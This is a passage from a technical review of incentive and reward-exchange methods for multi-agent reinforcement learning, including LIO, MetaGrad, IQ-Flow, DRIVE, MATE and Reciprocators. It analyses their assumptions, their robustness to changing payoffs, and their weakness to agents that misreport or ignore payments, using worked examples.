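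The incentive a giver needs would also change with the recipient's learning algorithm. Suppose player 1 gives player 2 a reward of 1.1 for pulling the lever, which lowers player 2's extrinsic reward by 1. A policy-gradient learner gains 0.1 by pulling and, given enough time, learns to pull almost always. A Q-learner of the kind in the appendix settles on estimates of 0.1 for pulling and 0 for staying put. With τ = 1, it pulls only 52% of the time, and even the maximum incentive of 2 raises this to just 73%. A giver that expected a policy-gradient learner would judge 1.1 sufficient, but a Q-learner would pull the lever only about half the time.

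These consequences follow from the formulas. Yang and colleagues did not run LIO or MetaGrad with a wrong step size, with Q-learning recipients, or with recipients that update several times per change in the incentives. The slow learner in the asymmetric Escape Room and Ivanov and colleagues' contract planner did work with Q-learners, but neither differentiates through the recipient's update. Researchers have, however, tested whether a giver can do without direct access to the recipient's policy.

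### Estimating a policy from behaviour

A giver that cannot read a recipient's parameters can fit a model to the recipient's actions. Baumann and colleagues proposed choosing the parameters under which the observed moves are most likely:

θ̃ⱼ = argmax Σₜ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t)).

The planner then uses θ̃ⱼ in place of the real θⱼ. The paper proposes this because assuming access to agents' parameters is restrictive, and because agents in adversarial settings may have an incentive to conceal how they work. The paper leaves testing this substitution to future work.

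Yang and colleagues tested the idea in the decentralised version of LIO. After each episode, every player fits a model of each other player's policy. It then simulates that player's next update, using the fitted parameters θ̃ⱼ and the rewards that player received, and differentiates through the simulated update to adjust the incentives it gives. This version solved the two smaller Escape Rooms, though more slowly than the full method. The paper describes no result for it in Cleanup, where the policies are much larger networks that take images as input.

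Escape Room may be a forgiving test of the estimate. The giver judges a change in the recipient's policy by the sum of ∇ log π̂ⱼ times its own return, and the average of this is correct only if the model matches the recipient's actual behaviour. Suppose player 2 pulls the lever 10% of the time, but player 1's model puts it at 50%. In the lever example, player 1 gets 10 after a pull and −1 otherwise. Its average estimate of what more pulling is worth is

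0.1 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.95,

close to the correct 0.99. Now suppose player 1 gets 5 instead of −1 when the lever is up. The correct figure is 0.45, but the estimate becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × 5 = −1.75.

Player 1 would conclude that pulling hurts it and would reduce the reward it gives for pulling. Subtracting the average return before multiplying fixes the error in this two-move example. Even without that subtraction, the error doesn't arise in Escape Room, because failing to open the door earns a negative reward.

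The decentralised version still needs the other players' observations and individual rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that this is not an extra requirement, since a giver already needs the same information to choose sensible incentives. A giver does need to know which action it rewards, but a harvester can see that someone has cleaned the river without knowing everything the cleaner saw. This problem does not arise in Escape Room and the small Cleanup maps, because every player sees the whole game.

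A giver's model of a recipient can predict its behavior well but its learning poorly. For example, suppose two players each cooperate a quarter of the time, but one learns by adjusting that probability directly and the other by adjusting the θ in e^θ / (1 + e^θ). The same reward changes their probabilities by different amounts. The giver refits its model to the recipient's behavior after every episode, but the algorithm never compares the update the giver predicted with the change that followed.

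For MetaGrad, Yang and colleagues suggest the same substitute, which they call behavioural cloning, and cite LOLA and LIO as evidence that it works. They did not try it with MetaGrad's planner.

### IQ-Flow: learning from recorded play

IQ-Flow, by Guresti and colleagues, uses a planner that sets incentives without predicting how the players will learn. From recorded play, it works out which action would be best for a player and which would be best for the group, and adjusts the incentives until the two are the same. In a matrix game, this reverses both reasons to defect, so that R exceeds T and S exceeds P. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and any player that learns to pursue its own reward should come to cooperate.

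The planner stores the players' moves and rewards in a buffer and trains three sets of value estimates for each player:

- the value of each action for the group's total extrinsic reward;
- its value for the player's own extrinsic reward;
- its value for the player's own reward with incentives added.

Each set estimates what an action is worth if the player goes on to act as well as possible by that measure. The recorded players may never have acted that way, so the planner needs a method that can learn about better behaviour than the data contains. Guresti and colleagues use Implicit Q-Learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine developed for learning from fixed data. For each state, the method fits a value that leans towards the best recorded actions by penalising underestimates more than overestimates, and it does not guess about actions missing from the data. If two actions are equally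 common in the data and worth 0 and 10, an ordinary average gives 5. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the fitted value is 9.

The planner then takes a recorded situation, holds the other players' actions fixed and finds which of the player's actions is best for the group and which is best for the player once incentives are included. If they differ, a dilemma remains, and the planner changes the incentives to raise the player's estimated value of the action that is best for the group relative to the alternatives. To calculate how changing the incentives would affect those estimates, it differentiates through an update of its own value network. The method therefore still looks ahead through a learning step, but the step is the planner's own, so the planner has the exact update rule.

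If the two actions agree, this part of the objective no longer applies. The look-ahead planners have no such stopping point, because they gain from a larger bonus whether or not the current one is sufficient. Guresti and colleagues report that IQ-Flow can work without a penalty for giving incentives, although adding one improved its results in Cleanup.

Guresti and colleagues tested IQ-Flow in three environments. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with incentives between 0 and 2, the planner changed the payoffs so that neither greed nor fear remained. In Escape Room it reached the best total extrinsic reward, 28 in ER(5, 2) and 45 in ER(10, 5). MetaGrad also reached 28 in the five-player game, but more slowly. In the ten-player game, Guresti and colleagues' version of MetaGrad did about as badly as having no incentives, although Yang and colleagues had reported a near-optimal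 result. Gasztowtt and colleagues also had trouble with MetaGrad, so it may be sensitive to settings that are easy to get wrong, but both groups that had trouble with it were promoting a rival method.

In two-player Cleanup on the 7 by 7 map, IQ-Flow performed as well as players that share the total reward, which served as an upper limit, and MetaGrad came close. Both planners gave the cleaner similar incentives, but MetaGrad also rewarded the harvester, who needed no incentive. Late in training, IQ-Flow's results varied widely between runs. Guresti and colleagues attribute this to the players' policies becoming too disconnected from the incentive mechanism. To stabilise training, they reset the players to learn from scratch every 1,000 episodes and measured performance every 500 episodes.

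The resets weaken the claim that the planner is independent of the players, because a planner that faces agents built by other people cannot make them forget what they have learned. The results with incentives learned beforehand and then frozen are stronger evidence, because new players learned from those incentives without the planner having to adjust to the players.

Guresti and colleagues state that IQ-Flow makes no assumptions about the players' policies or learning algorithms. This is a fair description of its inputs, since it doesn't need the players' parameters, gradients or step sizes. It does need each player's moves and extrinsic rewards, and the recorded play must include the cooperative actions. It also assumes that players value incentives like any other reward and eventually find the action that earns them most. A player that discounted future rewards much more heavily than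 the planner's estimates do might still defect. The experiments used only policy-gradient and actor-critic players, the same kinds that LIO and MetaGrad assume, so the wider claim rests on the method's design rather than on tests.

### Recipients that ignore payments, and givers that flood them

In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when one agent in a group of LIO agents departs from the rules. They ran Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times each in a robot simulator, using the original LIO agents' learning settings.

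In one test, an agent ignored the incentives it received and learned only from its extrinsic reward, while still giving incentives to the others as LIO prescribes. It obtained the maximum reward in every run of both games. In Escape Room, the group also settled on a solution sooner.

| Game | Episodes to converge, all LIO | Episodes to converge, one agent ignores payments |
|---|---|---|
| ER(2, 1) | 20,000 | 12,500 |
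| ER(4, 2) | 14,000 | 10,500 |

A likely reason is that ordinary LIO players start with identical roles and have to work out who pulls the lever. If one agent won't pull it for any payment, that question is settled early. This doesn't lower the group's total reward, because someone has to leave through the door anyway, but it ensures that this agent is among those who leave. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same unresponsiveness to payment leads the agent to defect against a partner who is paid to cooperate.

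A recipient that ignores payments can also waste the giver's reward. LIO's formula predicts that a larger payment will make the desired action more common, as long as the recipient sometimes takes that action by chance. A giver that still assumes the recipient accepts its payments would keep raising a payment that has no effect, until the charge for giving or the payment ceiling stopped it.

Nikkhoo and colleagues also let one agent send the others a large constant reward whatever they did, and the success rate in Escape Room fell sharply. They explain that the constant swamps every other reward, which makes the recipients' gradient zero and stops them learning. But in an episode of fixed length, a constant reward adds nothing to the average gradient and leaves the other rewards' contribution in place. The damage comes from individual updates. In the lever example with a learning rate of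 0.1, suppose a recipient that pulls half the time pulls the lever and receives 100. Its θ rises by 5, which lifts its probability of pulling to over 99%. If it stays put instead, the probability falls below 1%. Either way, the recipient gets stuck on whatever it did first. Escape Room episodes also end when somebody leaves, so a gift at every step gives the recipients a reason to keep the door closed.

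In a third test, one agent refused to take part. The others still usually succeeded in ER(4, 2), which needs only two agents to pull the lever and one to leave. ER(4, 3) needs all four agents, three to pull the lever and one to leave.

Nikkhoo and colleagues also designed an agent that tries to minimise its total reward, including payments. Paying this agent to pull the lever makes it less likely to pull, so a giver that assumes it is paying an ordinary learner would adjust its payments in the wrong direction.

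### Recipients that hold back or misreport

Nikkhoo and colleagues programmed their agents' misbehaviour in advance. A more capable recipient could work out how the giver adjusts its payments and exploit that, for instance by cooperating only some of the time.

The lever example shows how a recipient could gain by holding back. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the charge is 0.1 per unit and the payment has a ceiling of 2. If the recipient pulls with probability p, the payment for pulling rises as long as 1.1 × p(1 − p)² exceeds 0.1, which holds for p between roughly 12% and 61%. An ordinary recipient learns to pull more often and passes 61%, after which its payment falls. If the recipient keeps to 60%, the payment rises to the ceiling. The recipient then gains a net 1 from each pull, after its loss of 1, or 0.6 a round on average. In LIO's Escape Room experiments, reliable cooperators ended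 up with payments of less than 1 and so lost by pulling. Holding back would be better for the recipient but would cut the pair's total extrinsic reward from 9 a round to 5.

To do this on purpose, a recipient would have to anticipate the giver's learning, as a LOLA agent anticipates its opponent's. The recipients in the LIO and MetaGrad experiments follow their own reward step by step and cannot plan this way. The example is therefore an argument about the learning rule and is not supported by an experiment.

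A recipient could also mislead the giver about what it has done. LIO's players disclose their actions before the incentive functions set the payments, and the method assumes the disclosures are true. Even accurate disclosures can be a poor measure of cooperation. In Cleanup, the harvester eventually paid for cleaning shots that missed, so a recipient could have earned payments without clearing any waste. Decentralised LIO and IQ-Flow also use the recipients' own rewards. A player that understated what it gains from cooperating could cause IQ-Flow's planner to treat the situation as a dilemma and pay it for cooperating when it would have done so anyway.

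Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if participants do best by reporting their private information truthfully. Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that incentive compatibility generally does not apply to simulations with learning agents, for three reasons. First, agents may have no private preferences in a social dilemma whose payoffs everyone knows. Second, an agent's preferences are its reward function, which changes as the planner changes the incentives, so the agent has no fixed private valuation to report. Third, these simulations are used to study how behaviour changes, not to reach an equilibrium.

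The first reason holds for Escape Room, where the payoffs are public. The second is less convincing, because the extrinsic part of the reward stays fixed while the incentives change, and a planner may have to ask for it. The third applies to simulations but doesn't help when agents with different owners meet in practice, which is the future Yang and colleagues give as their motivation. In their simulated economy, the planner's network does not receive the players' skills or preferences, but the program that trains it calculates the players' rewards from the exact formula. An outside planner would have to get that information from the players or estimate it.

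Chelărescu's review is mostly about deception by givers, but several of its points also apply to recipients. It reports no new experiments. As evidence that a single corrupted source of information can ruin a group, it cites Lin and colleagues (2020), who manipulated what one member of a trained team observed in the video game StarCraft II and reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%. That team had a common goal and no incentive payments, so the result shows how fragile learned cooperation can be but does not measure the risk for a planner that pays incentives.

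Chelărescu discusses several ways to detect or discourage deception. Testing agents repeatedly and classifying them by their behaviour assumes that an agent once caught cheating will always cheat. He considers this unethical because it means tempting agents to see whether they give in, and suggests that observing them over a communication channel would be less intrusive. Agents could also refuse incentives from givers with a bad reputation, or punish anyone who gains an unfair advantage, though they would first have to know that the advantage came from deception. Training agents against copies of themselves prepares them only for the kinds of deception those copies discover.

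Baumann and colleagues recommend designing agents whose intentions are as transparent as possible and that make it easy to give rewards and punishments. This would help a giver, but the owner of a transparent agent would have to accept that others could exploit it more easily.

### Language models as recipients

None of the recipients in the LIO, MetaGrad and IQ-Flow experiments were language models. Gasztowtt and colleagues used language models only as planners that set prices for ordinary reinforcement learners. It is therefore an open question whether these methods' learned payments would produce cooperation between language-model agents, and what follows is an argument about how the assumptions would change for such agents.

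A language model can change its behaviour within a conversation while its parameters θ stay fixed. If another agent offers it a payment in the text, its next action may change at once, but the derivative of θ̂ⱼ with respect to the payment is zero, so the look-ahead rules of LIO and MetaGrad cannot capture the payment's effect. A giver would need to know how the model's next action depends on the offer. If the giver can reach the model only through messages, it would have to learn this by trying different offers.

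If a recipient reacts to a payment immediately, contracts like those of Ivanov and colleagues would suit it better than payments that work only through later updates. Gasztowtt and colleagues let players adapt before measuring the result, which doesn't require access to the recipient's parameters either.

It would be harder to know whether a language model treats the payment as reward. A reinforcement learner is programmed to add incentives to its reward. A language model that reads "you will receive 2 points" has no such step, and the offer's effect may depend on the model's instructions, its training and the wording. Any effect may also disappear when the conversation ends, unless the model keeps a record of it. If a developer later trains the model by reinforcement learning on rewards that include the payments, the incentives do affect its parameters, and the giver again needs to know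 the update rule, the step size and the number of updates.

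## Exchanging rewards without modelling the other's learning

Agents can adjust each other's rewards by a fixed rule that responds to what has just happened in the game, without predicting a recipient's next update. The recipients learn from the adjusted rewards as usual, and nobody needs to know their parameters, step sizes or learning rules.

### How DRIVE swaps payoffs

Altmann and colleagues call their rule DRIVE, short for Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange. Each agent learns a value estimate V, its prediction of the reward still to come. After a step with reward r, it calculates

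TD = r + γ V(next state) − V(current state),

which is positive if the step went better than the agent expected. The agents then exchange messages.

1. An agent whose TD is zero or more sends r to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
2. Each neighbour replies with a gap, its own average reward in the current epoch (a block of training) minus r.
3. The sender adds the gap to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the same gap from its own.

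An agent with several neighbours uses only the lowest gap it received and the lowest it sent.

If player 1 keeps defecting and player 2 keeps cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, player 1 gets 0 and sends that value to player 2. Player 2 has an average reward of −3 and replies with −3 − 0 = −3. Player 1's reward becomes 0 + (−3) = −3, and player 2's becomes −3 − (−3) = 0. When both players make the same move, the gaps are zero and their rewards don't change.

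| Player 1's move | Partner cooperates, before | Partner cooperates, after | Partner defects, before | Partner defects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

After the exchange, cooperating earns 2 more than defecting whatever the partner does.

Agents learn their value estimates from the adjusted rewards, so one that consistently defects comes to expect −3 a round. Its raw reward of 0 still counts as better than expected, so it keeps sending.

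With two players, the exchange only transfers reward from one to the other. In larger groups it can increase the total reward, because a defector loses only the largest gap, while each neighbour it exploited receives its own compensation.

### What the proof covers

Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperation the better choice in every Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the partner does. They state that this changes the incentives but does not guarantee that learning converges to cooperation.

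The proof also assumes that the averages have settled, so the exploited player's average is already −3. This matters for players who only occasionally change their move. If only one player sends, its adjusted reward is r + (average − r), which is its neighbour's average. A single defection against a partner that has averaged −1 therefore earns −1, the same as cooperating. Player 1 loses only later, as repeated defections lower its partner's average.

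The rule has a stronger effect in the other direction. If both players have been defecting and player 2 cooperates once, player 1 gets a reward of 0 and sends that number to player 2. Player 2's average reward is about −2, so its −3 becomes −1, which is better than the −2 it would have got by defecting again. DRIVE therefore immediately rewards the first cooperation after mutual defection, but it hardly punishes the first defection after mutual cooperation. Altmann and colleagues chose the average over the latest reward so that one lucky or unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

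The exchange uses no fixed amounts, so it adapts to the size of the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large, the gap is −30 instead of −3, and the swap works as before. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the gaps unchanged. Both results hold only if the change affects all agents equally. If only one agent's sensor drifts, the agents are comparing rewards in different units.

### MATE and the size of the token

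DRIVE grew out of MATE (mutual acknowledgment token exchange), in which agents exchange rewards of a fixed size. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An agent that did at least as well as expected sends each neighbour a token worth x. The neighbour adds x to its own reward and replies with +x if the sum is at least as good as it expected, and with −x otherwise. Each agent learns from its own reward plus the largest token it received and the lowest reply it got.

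In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators thank each other and each end up with R + 2x. A defector that exploits a cooperator gets a rejection and ends up with T − x, while the cooperator keeps the token and gets S + x. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if

x ≥ (T − R)/3 against a cooperator, and x ≥ P − S against a defector.

With payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2, these thresholds are 1/3 for greed and 1 for fear. The usual token of 1 only just meets the second, so an agent facing a defector gets −2 whether it cooperates or defects. If the payoffs grow at all while the token stays at 1, fear returns and the game resembles a Stag Hunt. Once they have more than tripled, greed returns too and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

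A larger token would tolerate more growth, but Phan and colleagues warn that an agent can use tokens well above the game's largest penalty to bribe the others. In the Coin Game, for example, a player loses 2 when another takes its coin. If the taker sends a token of 4, the victim ends up 2 ahead and may well reply with thanks, so both players learn that taking the other's coin is rewarded.

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with LIO, two kinds of gifting and naive learners, with 20 runs of each. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE matched LIO's high scores, while the gifting agents and naive learners ended in mutual defection. In the Coin Game with two and four players, MATE was clearly best and LIO came second. With two players, LIO's total was high but its share of correctly matched coins was low. Phan and colleagues suggest that one agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the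 other for keeping away.

In Harvest, most of the methods did about equally well with six players. With twelve, MATE reached the highest total reward and maintained it. LIO, the gifting agents and the naive learners improved at first, then declined as they began tagging each other to get the apples for themselves.

These results depend on how an agent judges its own situation. A version of MATE that compared each reward with the average so far, instead of using a value estimate, defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and could hardly tell its own coins from the others' in the Coin Game. Phan and colleagues explain that this comparison is short-sighted because a step with no reward may still lead to a good or bad outcome later.

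The fixed token remains MATE's main weakness. *MEDIATE* (2024), a later extension, tries to remove the need to set it before training.

### LIO and MATE under changing payoffs

Altmann and colleagues reran LIO, MATE and inequity aversion alongside DRIVE to test how much the size of the payoffs matters. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 150 rounds, the Coin Game with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. MATE's token was 1, and LIO's cap on incentives was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Coin Game and 0.25 in Harvest.

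With constant payoffs, DRIVE cooperated reliably in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DRIVE and MATE did best in the other games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-player Coin Game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then multiplied the payoffs by a factor that changed during training, in four ways. Since cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers a player's payoff by this factor, LIO's incentive cap of 3 is too low there once the factor reaches 3.

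| Change | Factor over 4,000 epochs | Can an incentive of 3 outweigh the gain from defecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Rises from 1 to 5 | Only for the first 2,000 epochs |
| Decay | Falls from 1 to about 0.02 | Yes, throughout |
| Steps | Starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs | Never |
| Fading wave | Swings between 1 and 0 and dies away | Yes, throughout |

Growth, decay and steps had no significant effect on DRIVE. The fading wave reduced its cooperation only briefly, when the factor came close to zero and the four payoffs were almost equal. LIO maintained its cooperation in the four-player Coin Game but lost much of it in the other games, most of all under the fading wave. MATE's cooperation fell in every case except steady growth in Harvest, sometimes below that of naive learners, and it did not recover from the dips that the wave caused.

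The cap explains LIO's trouble under growth and steps, but not under the wave or decay, where payoffs never exceeded their original size. In those cases, the incentives are more likely to be too large for the payoffs. As payoffs shrink, the giver gains less from a partner's cooperation but is charged the same for giving, so giving rewards may stop being worthwhile. Incentives that suited the old payoffs can also outweigh the new ones. In their shorter paper, Altmann and colleagues make a similar point about fixed payments, which become too strong when payoffs shrink.

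The experiments provide less evidence about payoffs that shift by a constant. Only the fading wave includes a shift, and it is 0.001, so the claim that DRIVE is robust to shifts depends on the proof.

At least one rival method also had a setting that kept it from succeeding. An inequity-averse agent loses β times the amount by which it is ahead of the other player, and Altmann and colleagues set β to 0.05, following earlier work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that exploits a cooperator then gets 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still much better than the −1 it would get for cooperating. A β above 1/3 would have removed the temptation to exploit a cooperator at any scale of payoffs, because the penalty grows with the payoffs. MATE's token of 1 was also the smallest that works in this game. DRIVE's main advantage is that it needs no such setting, but better settings for its rivals would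 probably have narrowed its lead.

### Shaping a partner through play

DRIVE and MATE change another agent's reward directly, which requires that agent to accept the change. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) instead introduces Reciprocators, agents that give themselves a bonus for returning the good or harm a partner does them. The partner receives only the ordinary rewards of the game, but these now depend on how it treated the Reciprocator.

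A Reciprocator measures the influence of a move as the return the other player can expect after that move, minus what it could expect if the mover had acted as it usually does. It then keeps a running balance:

balance ← balance + (partner's influence on me) − (my influence on the partner).

At each step, a Reciprocator's bonus is its previous balance times its current influence on its partner. A positive balance means it owes its partner, so it earns a bonus for helping and loses reward for doing harm. A negative balance reverses this.

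Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate half the time, and ignore the effects on later rounds. Cooperating rather than defecting raises the other player's payoff by 2, so compared with a player's usual play, cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting −1. If the partner cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance (the partner's influence minus the Reciprocator's) becomes 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator's bonus is 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Zhou and colleagues multiply the bonus by 5 in this game, so it easily outweighs the 1 point a player gives up by cooperating. The Reciprocator learns something close to tit-for-tat, and the partner learns that defecting leads to worse rounds.

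The test used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients. The table gives average scores when a naive learner faces different partners. One of them, MFOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), trains over many runs to learn how its opponent's learning responds.

| Partner | Naive learner's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.52 | −1.30 |
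| MFOS | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 |

The Reciprocator brought the naive learner's score close to −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and barely exploited it. MFOS earned much more for itself, but the naive learner did barely better against it than against another naive learner. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS gained only a little, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06.

When the players learned from sampled play instead, a Reciprocator's cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the naive learner almost always cooperates, its cooperation no longer differs from its usual play and so has no measured influence. The bonus fades, and the Reciprocator starts to defect for the extrinsic reward. This harms the naive learner, which begins to defect too, and the bonus returns.

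In the Coin Game, a naive learner facing a Reciprocator learned to pick up mostly its own coins, and both players earned positive totals. MFOS mainly grabbed coins before its opponent could reach them. Two Reciprocators earned an average of about 8 per 32-step episode, compared with a published figure of about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

A Reciprocator does not need its partner's parameters or learning rule, but it must see its partner's moves and rewards, and its designers chose the size of the bonus by hand for each game. It also needs moves that can help or harm its partner. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the player who can leave has almost no such moves, because the other player loses 1 for pulling the lever whatever the first player does, and so needs a payment to pull it.

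### When players are unequal

Inequity aversion also works without modelling anyone's learning, but it assumes that a player who earns less has been treated unfairly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption fails when players receive different payoffs for the same behaviour.

In their example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but B has a previous conviction and serves five extra years in every outcome.

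| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A: −1, B: −6 | A: −3, B: −5 |
| A defects | A: 0, B: −8 | A: −2, B: −7 |

If both cooperate, B earns 5 less than A. If B defects against a cooperating A, B earns only 2 less, so A is still ahead despite being the victim. An inequity-averse B loses α for every unit by which it trails, so defecting now gains it 1 + 3α instead of 1. The fairness reward therefore strengthens B's temptation to defect.

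Demir and colleagues found such effects in a ten-player Harvest where half the players earned 1.5 per apple and the other half 0.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for trailing that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the apples. They also tried social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' rewards to its own departs from a target. Both groups then fired their beams equally often, but high earners were hit more, which the researchers conclude was because low earners were targeting them to close the gap.

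Their remedy is to compare agents by where each one's reward falls between the lowest and highest it has received, instead of by raw reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation then gives both players 0.67, while exploitation gives the exploiter 1 and the other player 0. They also let designers put more weight on the social term for agents with more influence, and replaced global information with estimates that agents share when they meet. With these changes, high and low earners in the Coin Game learned to collect almost only their own coins, and in Harvest one kind of player was no longer hit more often than the other. The designer still has to choose each agent's weight, and the experiments covered only two kinds of player at a time.

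DRIVE also compares raw rewards, but it should still work in the prisoners' game. A always has the higher reward, so after a while only A sends, and each player ends up with roughly the other's payoff. A player who receives its partner's payoff does best by cooperating. This calculation assumes steady play between two players. Altmann and colleagues assume equal players in their analysis and list unequal ones as future work.

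### Agents that break the protocol

Exchange rules depend on agents reporting their situation honestly. Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that ignored the protocol entirely, never sent tokens, or disregarded the replies. In the four-player Coin Game, each deviation lowered the group's total reward, though it stayed above that of naive learners. Ignoring the protocol did the most damage, while the group with an agent that disregarded replies still did slightly better than LIO. In Harvest, where the other eleven agents followed the rules, none of the deviations had a noticeable effect.

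All three deviations let the agent escape punishment, but none involved false replies. The results also describe the group, so they don't show whether the agent that broke the rules benefited.

Altmann and colleagues analyse deviations from DRIVE only theoretically. A defector that never sends its reward gets no reply and keeps the full 0, while its partner gets −3. They argue that such an agent forgoes the benefits of exchange and gains no stable advantage. This is hard to accept in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because the agent earns 0 instead of −1 by defecting against a cooperator and still receives compensation whenever an honest partner exploits it. The partner would then do better to defect as well.

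Larger groups offer some protection, since a defector that sends is punished as long as one neighbour answers truthfully. But the defector still has to report its own gains, and Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never sends.

False replies can do more harm. Suppose two players cooperate, player 2 sends its −1, and player 1 claims an average of −11. The gap is −10, so player 2 ends up with −11 for cooperating and player 1 is credited with 10. Because a sender uses only the lowest reply, one liar among many honest neighbours can cause this harm. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In MATE, a false reply lowers the sender's reward by at most one token, so the fixed token value that makes MATE sensitive to the payoffs also limits the harm a liar can do. MATE also reveals less, since agents exchange tokens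 and never their actual rewards.

### When cooperating means taking different roles

A designed rule also fixes in advance what counts as exploitation. DRIVE treats a lasting reward gap between neighbours as a sign that one is exploiting the other. This assumption suits the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game and Harvest, where cooperating players behave alike and earn about the same. Altmann and colleagues did not test DRIVE on Escape Room or Cleanup, where the best outcome requires one player to work while another collects the reward.

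In ER(2, 1), player 1 gets 10 for leaving through the door, while player 2 loses 1 by pulling the lever. Player 1 sends 10, and player 2, whose average is about −1, replies with −11. The exchange leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 10. Player 1 would then do better to stay at the start for 0, and both players would want to be the one pulling the lever. The player at the lever needs a reward of only slightly more than 1, but the transfer is so much larger that it removes the other player's reason to leave. LIO's players learned which actions to reward, so they could reward pulling the lever and let the player at the door keep the rest of the 10.
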